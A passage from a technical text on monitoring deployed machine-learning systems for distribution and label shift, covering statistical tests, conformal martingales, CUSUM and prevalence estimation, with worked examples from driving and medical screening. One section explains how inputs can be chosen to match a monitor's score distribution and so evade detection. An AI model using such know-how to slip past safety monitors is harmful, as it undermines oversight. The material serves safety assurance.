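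Guérin and colleagues ask whether this output is wrong, while the defenders ask whether the test evidence applies here, which is the question that bears on stationarity. The network's failure to detect the man in dark clothes at night is one of the errors already included in the 3%. Missing him is dangerous, but it is no sign that conditions have changed, so a novelty detector should not flag him. It should flag the person in costume, whatever the network outputs.

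A single flagged image is weak evidence that the input distribution has changed, because rare images also turn up when it hasn't. Conversely, the detector may flag none of the extra night images in the winter case, although they double the error rate.

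## Can monitors see a change in the mix of familiar inputs?

Take a pedestrian detector that is better than the one in the earlier examples and errs on only 0.5% of day images and 4% of night images. With 10% night images in the test set, its validated error rate is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%

Then the cars' owner moves most trips to the evening, and night images come to make up 60% of the total. The error rate becomes

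0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.6%

That is three times the figure in the safety case. As in the winter example, every image is familiar, so the change is visible only across many images.

Anyone who counted the night images would quickly notice a change in their share. When they make up 10% of the total, fewer than 1 in 100 random samples of nine images will contain four or more of them, compared with nine in ten samples when they make up 60%.

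### How many images a count needs

Suppose an engineer counts the night images in a window and wants a false alarm in at most 1% of unchanged windows and an alarm in 90% of changed ones. The window then has to contain roughly this many independent images:

| Night images in operation | Error rate | Window, one quantity tested | Window, 100 quantities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.92% | 3,100 | 5,900 |
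| 15% | 1.03% | 530 | 990 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 150 | 270 |
| 60% | 2.6% | 9 | 19 |

Detecting a change half as large takes a window three to four times as long. The last column is for an engineer who doesn't know which condition will change and so tracks 100 quantities at once. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, each test can have a false alarm rate of at most 0.01% (a Bonferroni correction). This only roughly doubles the window.

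Whether the images are independent matters much more. Nine consecutive frames from a car camera cover about a second, so they are all day images or all night images. If an engineer instead took one random image from each drive, and the car made two drives a day, detecting a doubling of the night share would take about 75 days. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take more than four years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would collect the 3,100 drives needed to detect the smaller rise in under two days, but the fleet's average night share can stay at 10% while one car switches entirely to night work.

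A test that raises no alarm is also weaker evidence than a direct estimate of the night share. If 55 of the last 500 drives were at night, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the night share is below about 14%. If the error rate is still 0.5% by day and 4% at night, the overall rate is then at most 0.99%. The engineer can use that number in a safety argument more easily than the absence of an alarm.

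Companies that monitor deployed models often use a fixed scale instead. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes the dominant one, the Population Stability Index (PSI):

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ is the share of category j in the reference sample and qⱼ its share in the window. By convention, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. When the night share doubles from 10% to 20%, the PSI is only 0.08, although the error rate has risen by 40%.

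The same scale can also produce frequent false alarms. Ba builds on a 2021 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that when the mix has not changed, PSI · nm/(n + m) follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories, where n is the size of the reference sample and m is the size of the window. With ten categories and 100 images in both the reference sample and the window, the PSI would therefore exceed 0.10 in about 83% of unchanged windows.

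The factor nm/(n + m) is always less than n, so the size of the reference sample is another limit on detection. With 500 reference images, a window of a million images detects a change no better than a window of 500 would if the reference mix were known exactly. An engineer who treats a small reference sample as exact will also get too many false alarms. Ba calculates that with five categories and samples of equal size, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes about 31%.

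### Two-sample tests

Counting works if somebody has thought to count night images. A two-sample test is more general because it compares the whole distribution of a measurement in the window with its distribution in a reference sample.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one number per image, such as its brightness or one of the network's features. Write F(z) for the share of images whose value is at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

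D = max over z of |F_window(z) − F_reference(z)|

For a change in the mix, the gap has a simple form. If the night share rises from π to π′, while day images and night images each look as they did before, then

D = |π′ − π| · D(day, night)

where D(day, night) is the gap between the curves for pure day and pure night images. A measurement that separates day from night perfectly gives D = 0.5 for the change from 10% to 60%. One that overlaps heavily, with a day–night gap of 0.4, gives D = 0.2. With a large reference sample and a 1% false alarm rate, the alarm threshold is about 1.63/√m for a window of m images. A gap of 0.2 reaches it at about 66 images. For the rise from 10% to 12%, the gap is 0.008, and the window has to exceed 41,000 images.

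Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. It uses a similarity function κ that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their features move apart:

MMD² = average κ within the window + average κ within the reference − 2 × average κ between them

If the two samples come from the same distribution, images in the window resemble the reference images as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. To set the threshold, an engineer shuffles the images between the two samples many times and records how large MMD² gets by chance. When the mix changes, MMD² is proportional to the square of the change in proportion, (π′ − π)², so a rise of two percentage points produces 1/625 of the signal that a rise of fifty would.

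Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on MNIST's handwritten digits and the small photos of CIFAR-10. They simulated ten kinds of change, from faint noise to rotated images. The best method overall ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's ten softmax outputs, with a Bonferroni correction and a 5% false alarm rate. It detected these shares of the changes:

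| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large changes | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Small changes | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Some or all images of one class removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The last row is the closest to the night example, because every remaining image is familiar and only the proportions have changed. With 100 images, the test caught this change hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. (Estimating the new class frequencies from such outputs is a separate problem.)

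When the images themselves look slightly different, testing them in groups works much better than scoring them one at a time. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photos and ran them on another with the same classes. The smallest classifier, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% accuracy. Six scores for single images separated the two collections with AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.77. Tests on windows of 16 to 64 images generally did much better, and one test detected the change consistently with only 16 images.

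In a rough calculation that assumes scores follow bell curves and images are independent, averaging 16 scores makes the separation between the groups four times as large relative to their spread. This raises an AUROC of 0.77 for single images to more than 0.99 for windows of 16. Adding more features can reduce this benefit. In simulations, *Unsupervised and explainable authorization of change point in multivariate industrial data* (2026) found that detection was poor with short windows and got worse as the number of dimensions grew.

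With enough data, the tests also flag harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues split a set of object photos by viewing angle, and their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on both halves. They also found a highly significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A two-sided test can also raise an alarm when the share of night inputs falls, even though that lowers the error rate.

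### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) uses such comparisons in a safety monitor. The monitor stores the distribution of each feature for each class in the training data. In operation, it collects inputs in a buffer, groups them by the class the classifier assigns, and measures how far each class's feature distributions have moved from the stored ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance or a similar measure. If the distance is small, the system uses the classifier's output. If it is larger, the system gathers more data or hands over to a person.

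SafeML compares each class separately, so a change in class frequencies alone has little effect on the comparison. An increase in night images within each class would still affect it.

The distance is appealing because it should indicate accuracy even when no correct answers are available from operation. Aslansefat and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary, and it is thin. They used distances to estimate the accuracy of five classifiers on simple synthetic patterns. On a pattern called XOR, the estimates were fairly close to the true accuracy for four of the classifiers. The fifth was right only 51% of the time in its worst round, but the distance-based estimates ranged from 76% to 99%. These tests used held-out points from the same pattern, so the inputs had not shifted. The researchers also report a correlation between the distances and the type of traffic in an experiment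 on network attacks. This shows that the distances change with the traffic, but not that they track accuracy.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, proposed ways to choose the buffer size and threshold, which the original method left to the user. They set the buffer size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For classifiers trained on data from a driving simulator, this gave at most 91 frames, which they raised to 120, or four seconds of driving. For the threshold, they started with the distance between the training data and the test points that the classifier got wrong, then raised the threshold in small steps until it gave a good balance of hits and false alarms.

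Misclassified points lay roughly three to five times as far from the training data as correctly classified ones, for all three classifiers and all four distance measures they tried. But this compares a group of entirely wrong answers with a group of entirely right ones. Their test of the alarms was similarly extreme, counting a buffer as bad only if the classifier got all 120 frames wrong. In the night example, the error rate rises by less than two percentage points, so the network still classifies nearly all the images in any buffer correctly. Even in that test, one set of thresholds worked reasonably for simulated drivers with a moderate style, but the balance of hits and false alarms was far worse for dangerous drivers.

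Four seconds is also too short to measure a change in the mix. A four-second buffer filled after dark contains only night images, while night images make up 10% of the reference. A sensitive monitor would raise an alarm every evening, even if the car drove at night as often as planned.

More recent work has moved SafeML back towards single inputs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check photos of traffic signs in a simulated convoy of vehicles. The monitor measures the distance between a photo's colour values and those of the training set, then calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if nothing had changed. If the p-value for any of the three colour channels is 0.01 or less, the system treats the classifier as unreliable and falls back to a safer mode.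 This may help with a strangely coloured photo, but it can't detect a change in the proportions of familiar photos.

### Monitoring as a series of bets

A test on a fixed window gives one answer, but engineers want to monitor continuously. If they repeat a test with a 1% false alarm rate every day, they should expect three or four false alarms a year. Conformal test martingales avoid this build-up of false alarms by treating monitoring as a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

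Suppose a tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every image. If it is a night image, the capital grows sixfold, and if it is a day image, the capital shrinks to 4/9. With 10% night images, the bet is fair, because the average factor is

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1

With 60% night images, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by 0.6 · ln 6 + 0.4 · ln(4/9) ≈ 0.75 per image. The capital then typically passes 100 after six or seven images. A process that is fair in this sense is a martingale, and for any martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, Ville's inequality holds:

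P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

An alarm at a capital of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring continues.

Those odds required knowing both the old share and the new one. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, need neither. They give each observation a score and calculate its conformal p-value, the share of all observations so far with a lower score, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable (every ordering is equally likely), these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They place two bets against this uniformity. One multiplies its stake by 1.5 − p, which gains if small p-values become common, and the other multiplies its stake by 0.5 + p. The remaining third of the starting capital is not bet, and a little money moves among the three parts at each step.

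A martingale's capital shrinks while nothing changes. In the night example, it typically falls by a factor of about e^0.55 per image under the validation conditions. After 100 such images it is around e^−55, and a change that would have caused an alarm after seven images if it had come at the start now takes about 80 images to cause one.

The CUSUM procedure, which dates from 1954, solves this by measuring growth since the capital's lowest point. With bₙ as the factor by which the latest bet changes the capital, the CUSUM statistic is

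γₙ = bₙ · max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

and the alarm sounds when γₙ reaches c. The tester no longer has old losses to recover. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker: false alarms will eventually occur, but the average wait for the first one is at least c observations. With c = 1,000 and one image from each of two drives a day, that is at least 500 days. The change to 60% would typically cause an alarm after nine or ten drives.

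Classical CUSUM needs the distributions before and after the change, as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out, but the conformal version works without them.

### What the false alarm guarantee covers

Both guarantees concern only periods without a change. A tester who never bets keeps a capital of 1, which satisfies Ville's inequality, but never detects a change. In the example, a tester who bets on fewer night images does even worse, because the capital shrinks when the night share rises. Vovk and colleagues separate validity, which limits false alarms, from efficiency, which includes raising the alarm soon after a change, and write that achieving efficiency "is often an art". *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves the false alarm property but studies efficiency mainly by experiment.

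The difference showed up clearly when Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched the stream to red wines. With an alarm at 100, the median delay was 29 wines for a score based on the distance to the nearest training example. For the size of the prediction error of one model, a support vector regressor, it was 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs the alarm never came within the 1,000 red wines. The false alarm guarantee was identical in both cases. (The scores based on prediction errors also need the true quality ratings, which a car's monitor would not have.)

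The guarantee therefore gives the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. The false alarm rate has little effect on a Bayesian calculation of how strongly the absence of an alarm supports the claim that validation conditions still hold.

A slow monitor can lose its chance to detect a change. If it ranks each observation among all earlier ones, observations of the new kind gradually fill the comparison set and start to look normal. Vovk and colleagues saw some of their martingales stop growing for this reason. Comparing with a fixed reference sample avoids the problem but complicates the mathematics. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm with a fixed reference, but notes that detection still depends on the betting strategy. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety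 Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed reference without such a proof, so its guarantee is only nominal, and it checks that guarantee with experiments. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that the median detection delay of another fixed-reference method increased roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 unchanged observations.

The guarantees also depend on exchangeability, which ordinary driving violates because night images arrive in long runs. Such a run is expected every evening, but a martingale updated on every frame would give overwhelming evidence of a change.

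Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, met this problem in a simulated emergency brake. Consecutive camera frames were so alike that a martingale over the whole stream would have kept growing even in familiar conditions, so one of their two detectors used only the last 5 to 20 frames. In 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car, 92 of them with heavier rain than in training, both detectors caught every case of heavy rain within about a second on average, with at most two false alarms. The results are impressive for unfamiliar rain, but a one-second window can't show what share of driving happens at night.

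Vovk and colleagues suggest feeding the monitor randomly shuffled batches. For a car, a batch would have to cover weeks of drives, so the alarm would also take weeks to go off.

### Changes that leave the score unchanged

All these monitors first reduce an image to a few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues noted that the images could in principle change without changing the distribution of those numbers, but they guessed that this would be very unlikely unless someone did it deliberately.

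*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, January 2026) constructs such a change. The data are pairs of numbers (x, y) from a two-dimensional bell curve centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 for each number and a correlation of 0.5. The score is the true probability density of y given x, which is the ideal score for predicting y. The martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵ when the centre moved to (2, 2), but it did not grow when the centre moved to (20, 10), even though the old and new points then formed two separate clouds.

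The score depends only on how far y lies from its predicted value, x/2. At (2, 2), y is on average 1 above the prediction. At (20, 10), the average y and the prediction are both 10, so the errors are distributed exactly as before. The monitor therefore missed the change to (20, 10), but this was harmless because the predictions were still as good as before.

Hallberg Szabadváry (October 2026) gives a more worrying demonstration in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*. He trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits and used its highest softmax probability as the score. He then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter, chosen at random from the five with the closest scores. The martingale behaved as it did on digits, although the classifier could only label each letter as a digit. Letters chosen without matching scores set off the alarm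 quickly.

The general result is short. Let A(X) be the number that a monitor calculates from an input X, let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and suppose the inputs are independent. If

P(A(X) ≤ a) = Q(A(X) ≤ a) for every a

then the stream of scores after the change is statistically identical to the stream before it. Every alarm rule based on those scores, whether a window test, a martingale or a CUSUM chart, will sound exactly as often as it would have without the change. Its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. This covers the case where only the correct answers change, since no score calculated from the images can register that.

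Hallberg Szabadváry also measures how much of a change such a score hides. He splits the difference between the old distribution P and a new one T into two parts:

KL(P‖T) = KL(P‖Q*) + KL(Q*‖T)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Q* is T reweighted until its scores match those of P, like the selected letters. The first term measures the hidden part of the change, and the second measures the part visible in the scores. The hidden part is zero if the score is the likelihood ratio t(x)/p(x), where t and p are the new and old probability densities. But an engineer would have to know the change in advance to calculate this ratio.

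Using several scores helps. In the bell-curve example, Hallberg Szabadváry reports that adding a Mahalanobis distance reveals the hidden shift. But testing each score separately requires stricter thresholds, and any fixed set of scores can still miss some kinds of change.

Matching letters to digits took deliberate effort, and an attacker who knows the score could do the same, but an ordinary change in the mix can also leave the score's distribution unchanged. In the formula D = |π′ − π| · D(day, night), the gap D is zero for any change in the night share if the monitored score has the same distribution by day and by night. Suppose the monitor tracks the network's confidence, which has the same distribution at night as by day, but the network is wrong eight times as often at night. The night share could then go from 10% to 60% without changing the distribution of the score.

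Counting night images solves that problem but doesn't detect a change in the mix of night images. Suppose the 4% error rate at night is an average over lit streets, with 2% errors, and unlit roads, with 12%, and that a fifth of night images show unlit roads. If a new route raises that share to four-fifths, the night error rate rises to 10% and the overall rate from 0.85% to 1.45%, while night images still make up 10% of the total. The passed test is evidence that the car still drives at night as often as it did in validation, but not about which roads it uses.

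## Can a change in how common each class is be detected without labels?

Class frequencies can change unnoticed, just as the share of night images can. Half the images on the school route contain a pedestrian, compared with 20% in the test set, and this difference raises the network's error rate by half. If people on that route look like the people in the test images, the change is a label shift.

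An out-of-distribution detector that scores one image at a time cannot detect a change in how common each class is from any single image, because every image is still an ordinary member of a known class. Its false alarm rate may still change, as it does when night images become more common, but only if it flags one class more often than the other.

The network's outputs are much more informative. It predicts a pedestrian in 20.2% of the test images and 47.5% of the images from the school route.

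### From the positive rate to the prevalence

Medical screening is a simple setting in which to work this out. Suppose a classifier checks chest X-rays for a disease. It flags 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy people (its specificity). In the validation data, 10% of people have the disease (the prevalence), so the share of positive results is

0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%

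Some months later, 22% of results are positive, and nobody has confirmed any diagnoses yet. If sick people's X-rays look as they did before, and so do healthy people's, then sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The new prevalence π has to satisfy 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.22, which gives

π = (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 20%

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops the same idea for machine-learning classifiers with any number of classes, under the name black box shift estimation.

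Write P for the validation distribution, Q for the one in operation, and ŷ for the class that the classifier reports. The classifier is fixed, so how often it reports ŷ for members of class y depends only on what those members look like. If P(X|Y) has not changed, then Q(ŷ|y) = P(ŷ|y), and summing over the true classes gives

Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ|y) · Q(y) = Σ_y P(ŷ, y) · w(y), with w(y) = Q(y)/P(y)

Engineers can count Q(ŷ) in operation without labels. The values P(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, which records how often each reported class occurs together with each true class in the labelled validation data. There is one equation per class and one unknown per class, so in matrix form

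μ = C w, and therefore w = C⁻¹ μ

where μ lists the output frequencies in operation. For the screening example, the equations are

0.22 = 0.09 · w(sick) + 0.045 · w(healthy)

0.78 = 0.01 · w(sick) + 0.855 · w(healthy)

The solution is w(sick) = 2 and w(healthy) = 8/9, so the disease has become twice as common.

Lipton and colleagues need three conditions for this:

- The appearance of each class, P(X|Y), is the same in operation as in validation.
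- Every class that occurs in operation also occurs in the validation data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. For a yes-or-no classifier, this fails only if it flags healthy people exactly as often as sick ones.

Developers can check the last condition on their labelled data before release. The other two are claims about operation.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one gives a noisy estimate. With 1,000 new results and exactly known sensitivity and specificity, the standard error of the 20% estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the standard error would be almost 8 points.

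A small validation set also makes the corrected estimate imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is this large mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

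### Testing the outputs for a change

Detecting a change in class frequencies is easier than estimating the new frequencies. Under the same three conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the class frequencies are unchanged if and only if the output frequencies are unchanged. An engineer can therefore run an ordinary two-sample test on the outputs. With the 1% false alarm rate and 90% detection rate used earlier for night images, detecting the doubling in prevalence takes about 240 screening results, or about 150 confirmed diagnoses.

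One experiment tested detection without labels on handwritten digits, using 20,000 images each for training, validation and testing. The researchers removed a share of the fives from the training and validation sets, trained a small network, and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With no fives removed, the test raised false alarms no more often than intended. With half removed, it detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images directly, and nearly matched a test that used the true labels. Training the network for longer also improved detection.

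Tests on a classifier's outputs also detect prevalence changes better in medical images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on chest X-rays, mammograms and photos of the retina. Tests that compared image features found fewer than half of the prevalence changes on average, and output tests did significantly better. But output tests were nearly useless for changes unrelated to the diagnosis. When the share of female patients changed, output tests on the chest X-rays raised an alarm less than 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

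### Raising the alarm as results arrive

Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, use the CUSUM procedure to monitor one patient at a time. CUSUM multiplies its statistic by a likelihood ratio λ(x), which measures how much more probable the new observation is after the change than before it. Calculating this for an X-ray would normally require a model of X-rays. With fixed class appearance, the classifier's probability of disease, A(x), is enough:

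λ(x) = (π′/π − (1 − π′)/(1 − π)) · A(x) + (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

where π is the old prevalence and π′ the new one. For a rise from 10% to 20%, this is about 1.11 · A(x) + 0.89. An X-ray with a 90% probability of disease multiplies the statistic by 1.89, and one with a 1% probability multiplies it by 0.90. The formula assumes that A(x) is accurate at the old prevalence. If nobody knows the new prevalence, the monitor can average over a range of plausible values.

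Evans and G'Sell tested the method on records of 5,720 feverish children and teenagers in three Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. They simulated an outbreak by resampling the patients so that 68% had it. With one false alarm every 500 patients on average, the monitor needed about 26 patients to detect the outbreak from the classifier's probabilities, and about 12 if it received the true diagnoses. Needing only 26 is quick for a mediocre classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8. But the simulation guaranteed that patients within each class would look the same before and during the outbreak, because the "new" dengue patients came from the same records as the old ones.

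Other methods update their estimates of the class frequencies as new data arrive. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) presents one such method, which also assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same.

### Two explanations for the same positive rate

The rise to 22% could have happened without any extra cases of the disease. Suppose the prevalence is still 10%, but a harmless lung condition that looks exactly like the disease on an X-ray has spread. If one in nine people without the disease now has this condition, the classifier flags 1/9 × 90% + 8/9 × 5% = 14.4% of people without the disease. Its specificity has dropped from 95% to about 85.6%, and the positive rate is again 22%.

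A change can also leave the positive rate where it was. Suppose the prevalence doubles to 20% because a new form of the disease has appeared, and this form leaves no mark on an X-ray. Half of all sick people now have X-rays like those of healthy people. The sensitivity falls to the average of 90% and 5%, which is 47.5%, and the positive rate is

0.475 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 13.5%

This is exactly the rate from validation.

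| Situation | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive rate | Sick people missed per 1,000 screened | Healthy people flagged per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 10% | 90% | 95% | 13.5% | 10 | 45 |
| Disease twice as common | 20% | 90% | 95% | 22% | 20 | 40 |
| Harmless lookalike spreads | 10% | 90% | 85.6% | 22% | 10 | 130 |
| Invisible form doubles the cases | 20% | 47.5% | 95% | 13.5% | 105 | 40 |

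With the lookalike, the alarm is justified because conditions have changed, but the prevalence estimate is wrong, and a hospital that relied on it would prepare for patients who don't exist. The invisible form is far more dangerous because the number of missed patients rises more than tenfold while no alarm sounds and black box shift estimation gives a prevalence of 10%.

A more sophisticated monitor of the X-rays would not detect the invisible form, because the whole distribution P(X) is unchanged, not just the positive rate. As in validation, 10% of people have X-rays typical of the disease and 90% have X-rays typical of health.

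Evans and G'Sell simulated a case close to this one. They raised the share of one class from 40% to 70% and, at the same time, moved the two classes' average positions past each other, so that they partly swapped places. Their monitor took 541 observations to detect the rise, compared with 29 when the classes' appearance stayed fixed. That is longer than the average of about 500 observations between false alarms. Some broader tests took only 177 to 282 observations, because the inputs as a whole had still changed a little.

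### What unlabelled data can rule out

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that class appearance has changed. If a disease test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, its positive rate must lie between 5% (if nobody is sick) and 90% (if everybody is). A rate of 3% over many thousands of people would show that class appearance has changed, whatever the prevalence.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a stronger check. An engineer estimates the new class frequencies, reweights the labelled validation images to match them, and compares the result with the new images. If a clear difference remains, something other than the class frequencies has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues built a similar check into a tool that classifies changes as prevalence shifts, covariate shifts or mixtures of the two. The tool identified prevalence shifts correctly 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% of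 the time with 1,000.

These are good results, but the researchers produced the prevalence shifts by resampling labelled images, so the appearance of each class stayed fixed. The lookalike condition would pass the check because its X-rays are distributed exactly as they would be if the disease had become twice as common, with 20% typical of the disease and 80% typical of healthy patients. Even with unlimited data, the tool would report a prevalence shift. The invisible form would not reach the check, because there is no difference to detect.

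The estimate depends on the engineer's starting assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out that assuming either label shift or covariate shift is enough to determine the new relation between inputs and answers, but the two can give different results. In the screening example, label shift gives a prevalence of 20%. An engineer might instead assume that two-thirds of positive results and 1.2% of negative ones still come from sick people, as in validation. The same 22% rate of positive results would then imply a prevalence of 15.6%.

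Label shift can therefore be detected without labels if P(X|Y) is known to be fixed, but unlabelled data cannot in general confirm that it is. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise says that neither assumption can be verified without labels from the new setting. Support for either assumption has to come from knowledge of how the data arise.

### When class appearance is likely to stay fixed

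The assumption is most natural when the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms and objects cause images. Even then, it can fail if a third factor affects both. Lipton and colleagues note that with such a hidden factor, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly. In winter, for example, fewer people are on foot, and those who are wear thicker clothes.

To argue convincingly that only the class frequencies changed, an operator has to identify the cause and explain why it did not also change how each class looks. Consider a machine that sorts two kinds of metal part. If a customer orders more of one kind, and the parts come from the same production line as before, the operator has good reason to expect each kind to look the same. The operator would still have to show that the camera, the lighting and the definition of each kind had not changed.

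Medicine offers less support than the textbook example suggests, because prevalence and class appearance can change together. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are a matter of degree. Their example is diabetes, defined as fasting blood sugar of at least 7.0 mmol/L. If everyone's blood sugar rises, more people have diabetes, and more of them are far above the limit and easy to detect. More healthy people are also just below the limit, where a measurement error can make them false positives.

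*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked for this pattern in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Both effects raise the positive rate, which makes an outbreak easier to detect but distorts the estimate of its size. An earlier review cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues found that specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If that happened in the screening example while sensitivity stayed at 90%, the estimated prevalence would be 21% to 25% instead of 20%. The invisible form of the disease goes against the usual pattern, but an average over past studies gives little assurance that a new variant will follow it.

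Broad classes are another risk, because they can hide a change in the mix of their members. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with five classes, one for normal activity and four for types of network attack. When two attack types became five times as common, the share of attacks that the classifier recognised as attacks fell from 95.5% to 88.0%. Although each type of attack looked the same as before, the change in their mix made attacks as a whole look different. Engineers can reduce this risk by defining narrower classes, if they have enough labelled examples of each.

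Even a few labels collected during operation help. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines small labelled batches with larger unlabelled ones to detect a change in class frequencies sooner, though this still requires the appearance of each class to stay the same. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) tests whether incoming labelled outcomes support a correction that experts specified in advance. A positive result means that the correction predicts those outcomes better than the original model does, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of the shift.

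The assumption that pedestrians look the same as before is hard to justify on the school route, because many of the additional pedestrians are children, who are smaller than adults and may be harder for the network to recognise. If the network misses a larger fraction of children than of adults, the share of images in which it reports a pedestrian will rise by less than the share that contain one.

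## Why can a changed relation between inputs and correct answers leave no trace?

As with the invisible form of the disease in the screening example, a change that affects only the correct answers leaves the distribution of inputs the same. A short proof shows that a monitor without labels therefore cannot detect the change.

### The proof

Suppose a monitor receives n inputs, X₁ to Xₙ, and either raises an alarm (A = 1) or doesn't (A = 0). It may also use random numbers U, for instance to choose which images to inspect, provided they are independent of the inputs and the correct answers. The developers fix the network, the reference data and the thresholds before release, so

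A = a(X₁, …, Xₙ, U)

for some fixed function a, however complicated.

Now let P(Y|X) change while the stream of inputs keeps its distribution. The inputs and U together then have the same distribution as before. The same function applied to the same distribution gives the same distribution of results, so

P(A = 1 after the change) = P(A = 1 without the change) = α

where α is the false alarm rate. The miss rate for such a change is therefore 1 − α. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate misses 95% of these changes, and it can catch more of them only by raising more false alarms. A longer observation period doesn't help, because the argument holds for every n.

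The network's confidence is also a function of the input, as are its features, the disagreement among several networks, and a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. If any of these are added to the monitor, its output still depends only on the input. A second model that checks the first doesn't help either, unless it has information about the new correct answers.

The proof doesn't cover monitors that receive information about the correct answers beyond what the inputs contain. For example, a log of when drivers braked by hand depends on whether somebody was really in the road, so it can give a monitor information that the images don't and serve as a rough label.

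### A revised diagnostic criterion

Suppose a clinic uses software that diagnoses diabetes from routine blood tests. When its developers validated the software, the criterion for diabetes was a fasting blood sugar of at least 7.8 mmol/L. A committee then lowers the limit to 7.0. In this invented example, 60 of every 1,000 patients have a value of 7.8 or more, 40 are between the two limits, and 900 are below 7.0. At validation, the software was wrong about 10 of every 1,000 patients, none of them between the two limits.

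After the committee's decision, the software is also wrong about the 40 patients in the middle, so its error rate has risen from 1% to 5%. A patient with a value of 7.4 still gets "no diabetes", with the same confidence and explanation as before, and the share of positive results hasn't changed.

The general bound is easy to work out for yes-or-no questions. Let e be the validated error rate, s the share of inputs whose correct answer flips, and b the share whose answer flips and on which the software used to be wrong. The software is now right about the inputs in b and wrong about the other flipped ones, so the new error rate is

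e′ = e + (s − b) − b = e + s − 2b

It is highest when b = 0, which gives e′ = e + s. The error rate can therefore rise by the full share s without any effect on a label-free monitor. The lowest possible value is |s − e|, because b can't exceed either s or e. With e = 1% and s = 4%, the new rate must lie between 3% and 5%. A revision that flips more than 2e of the answers always makes the software worse. (With more than two classes, a wrong answer can stay wrong after the revision, but e + s is still the upper limit.)

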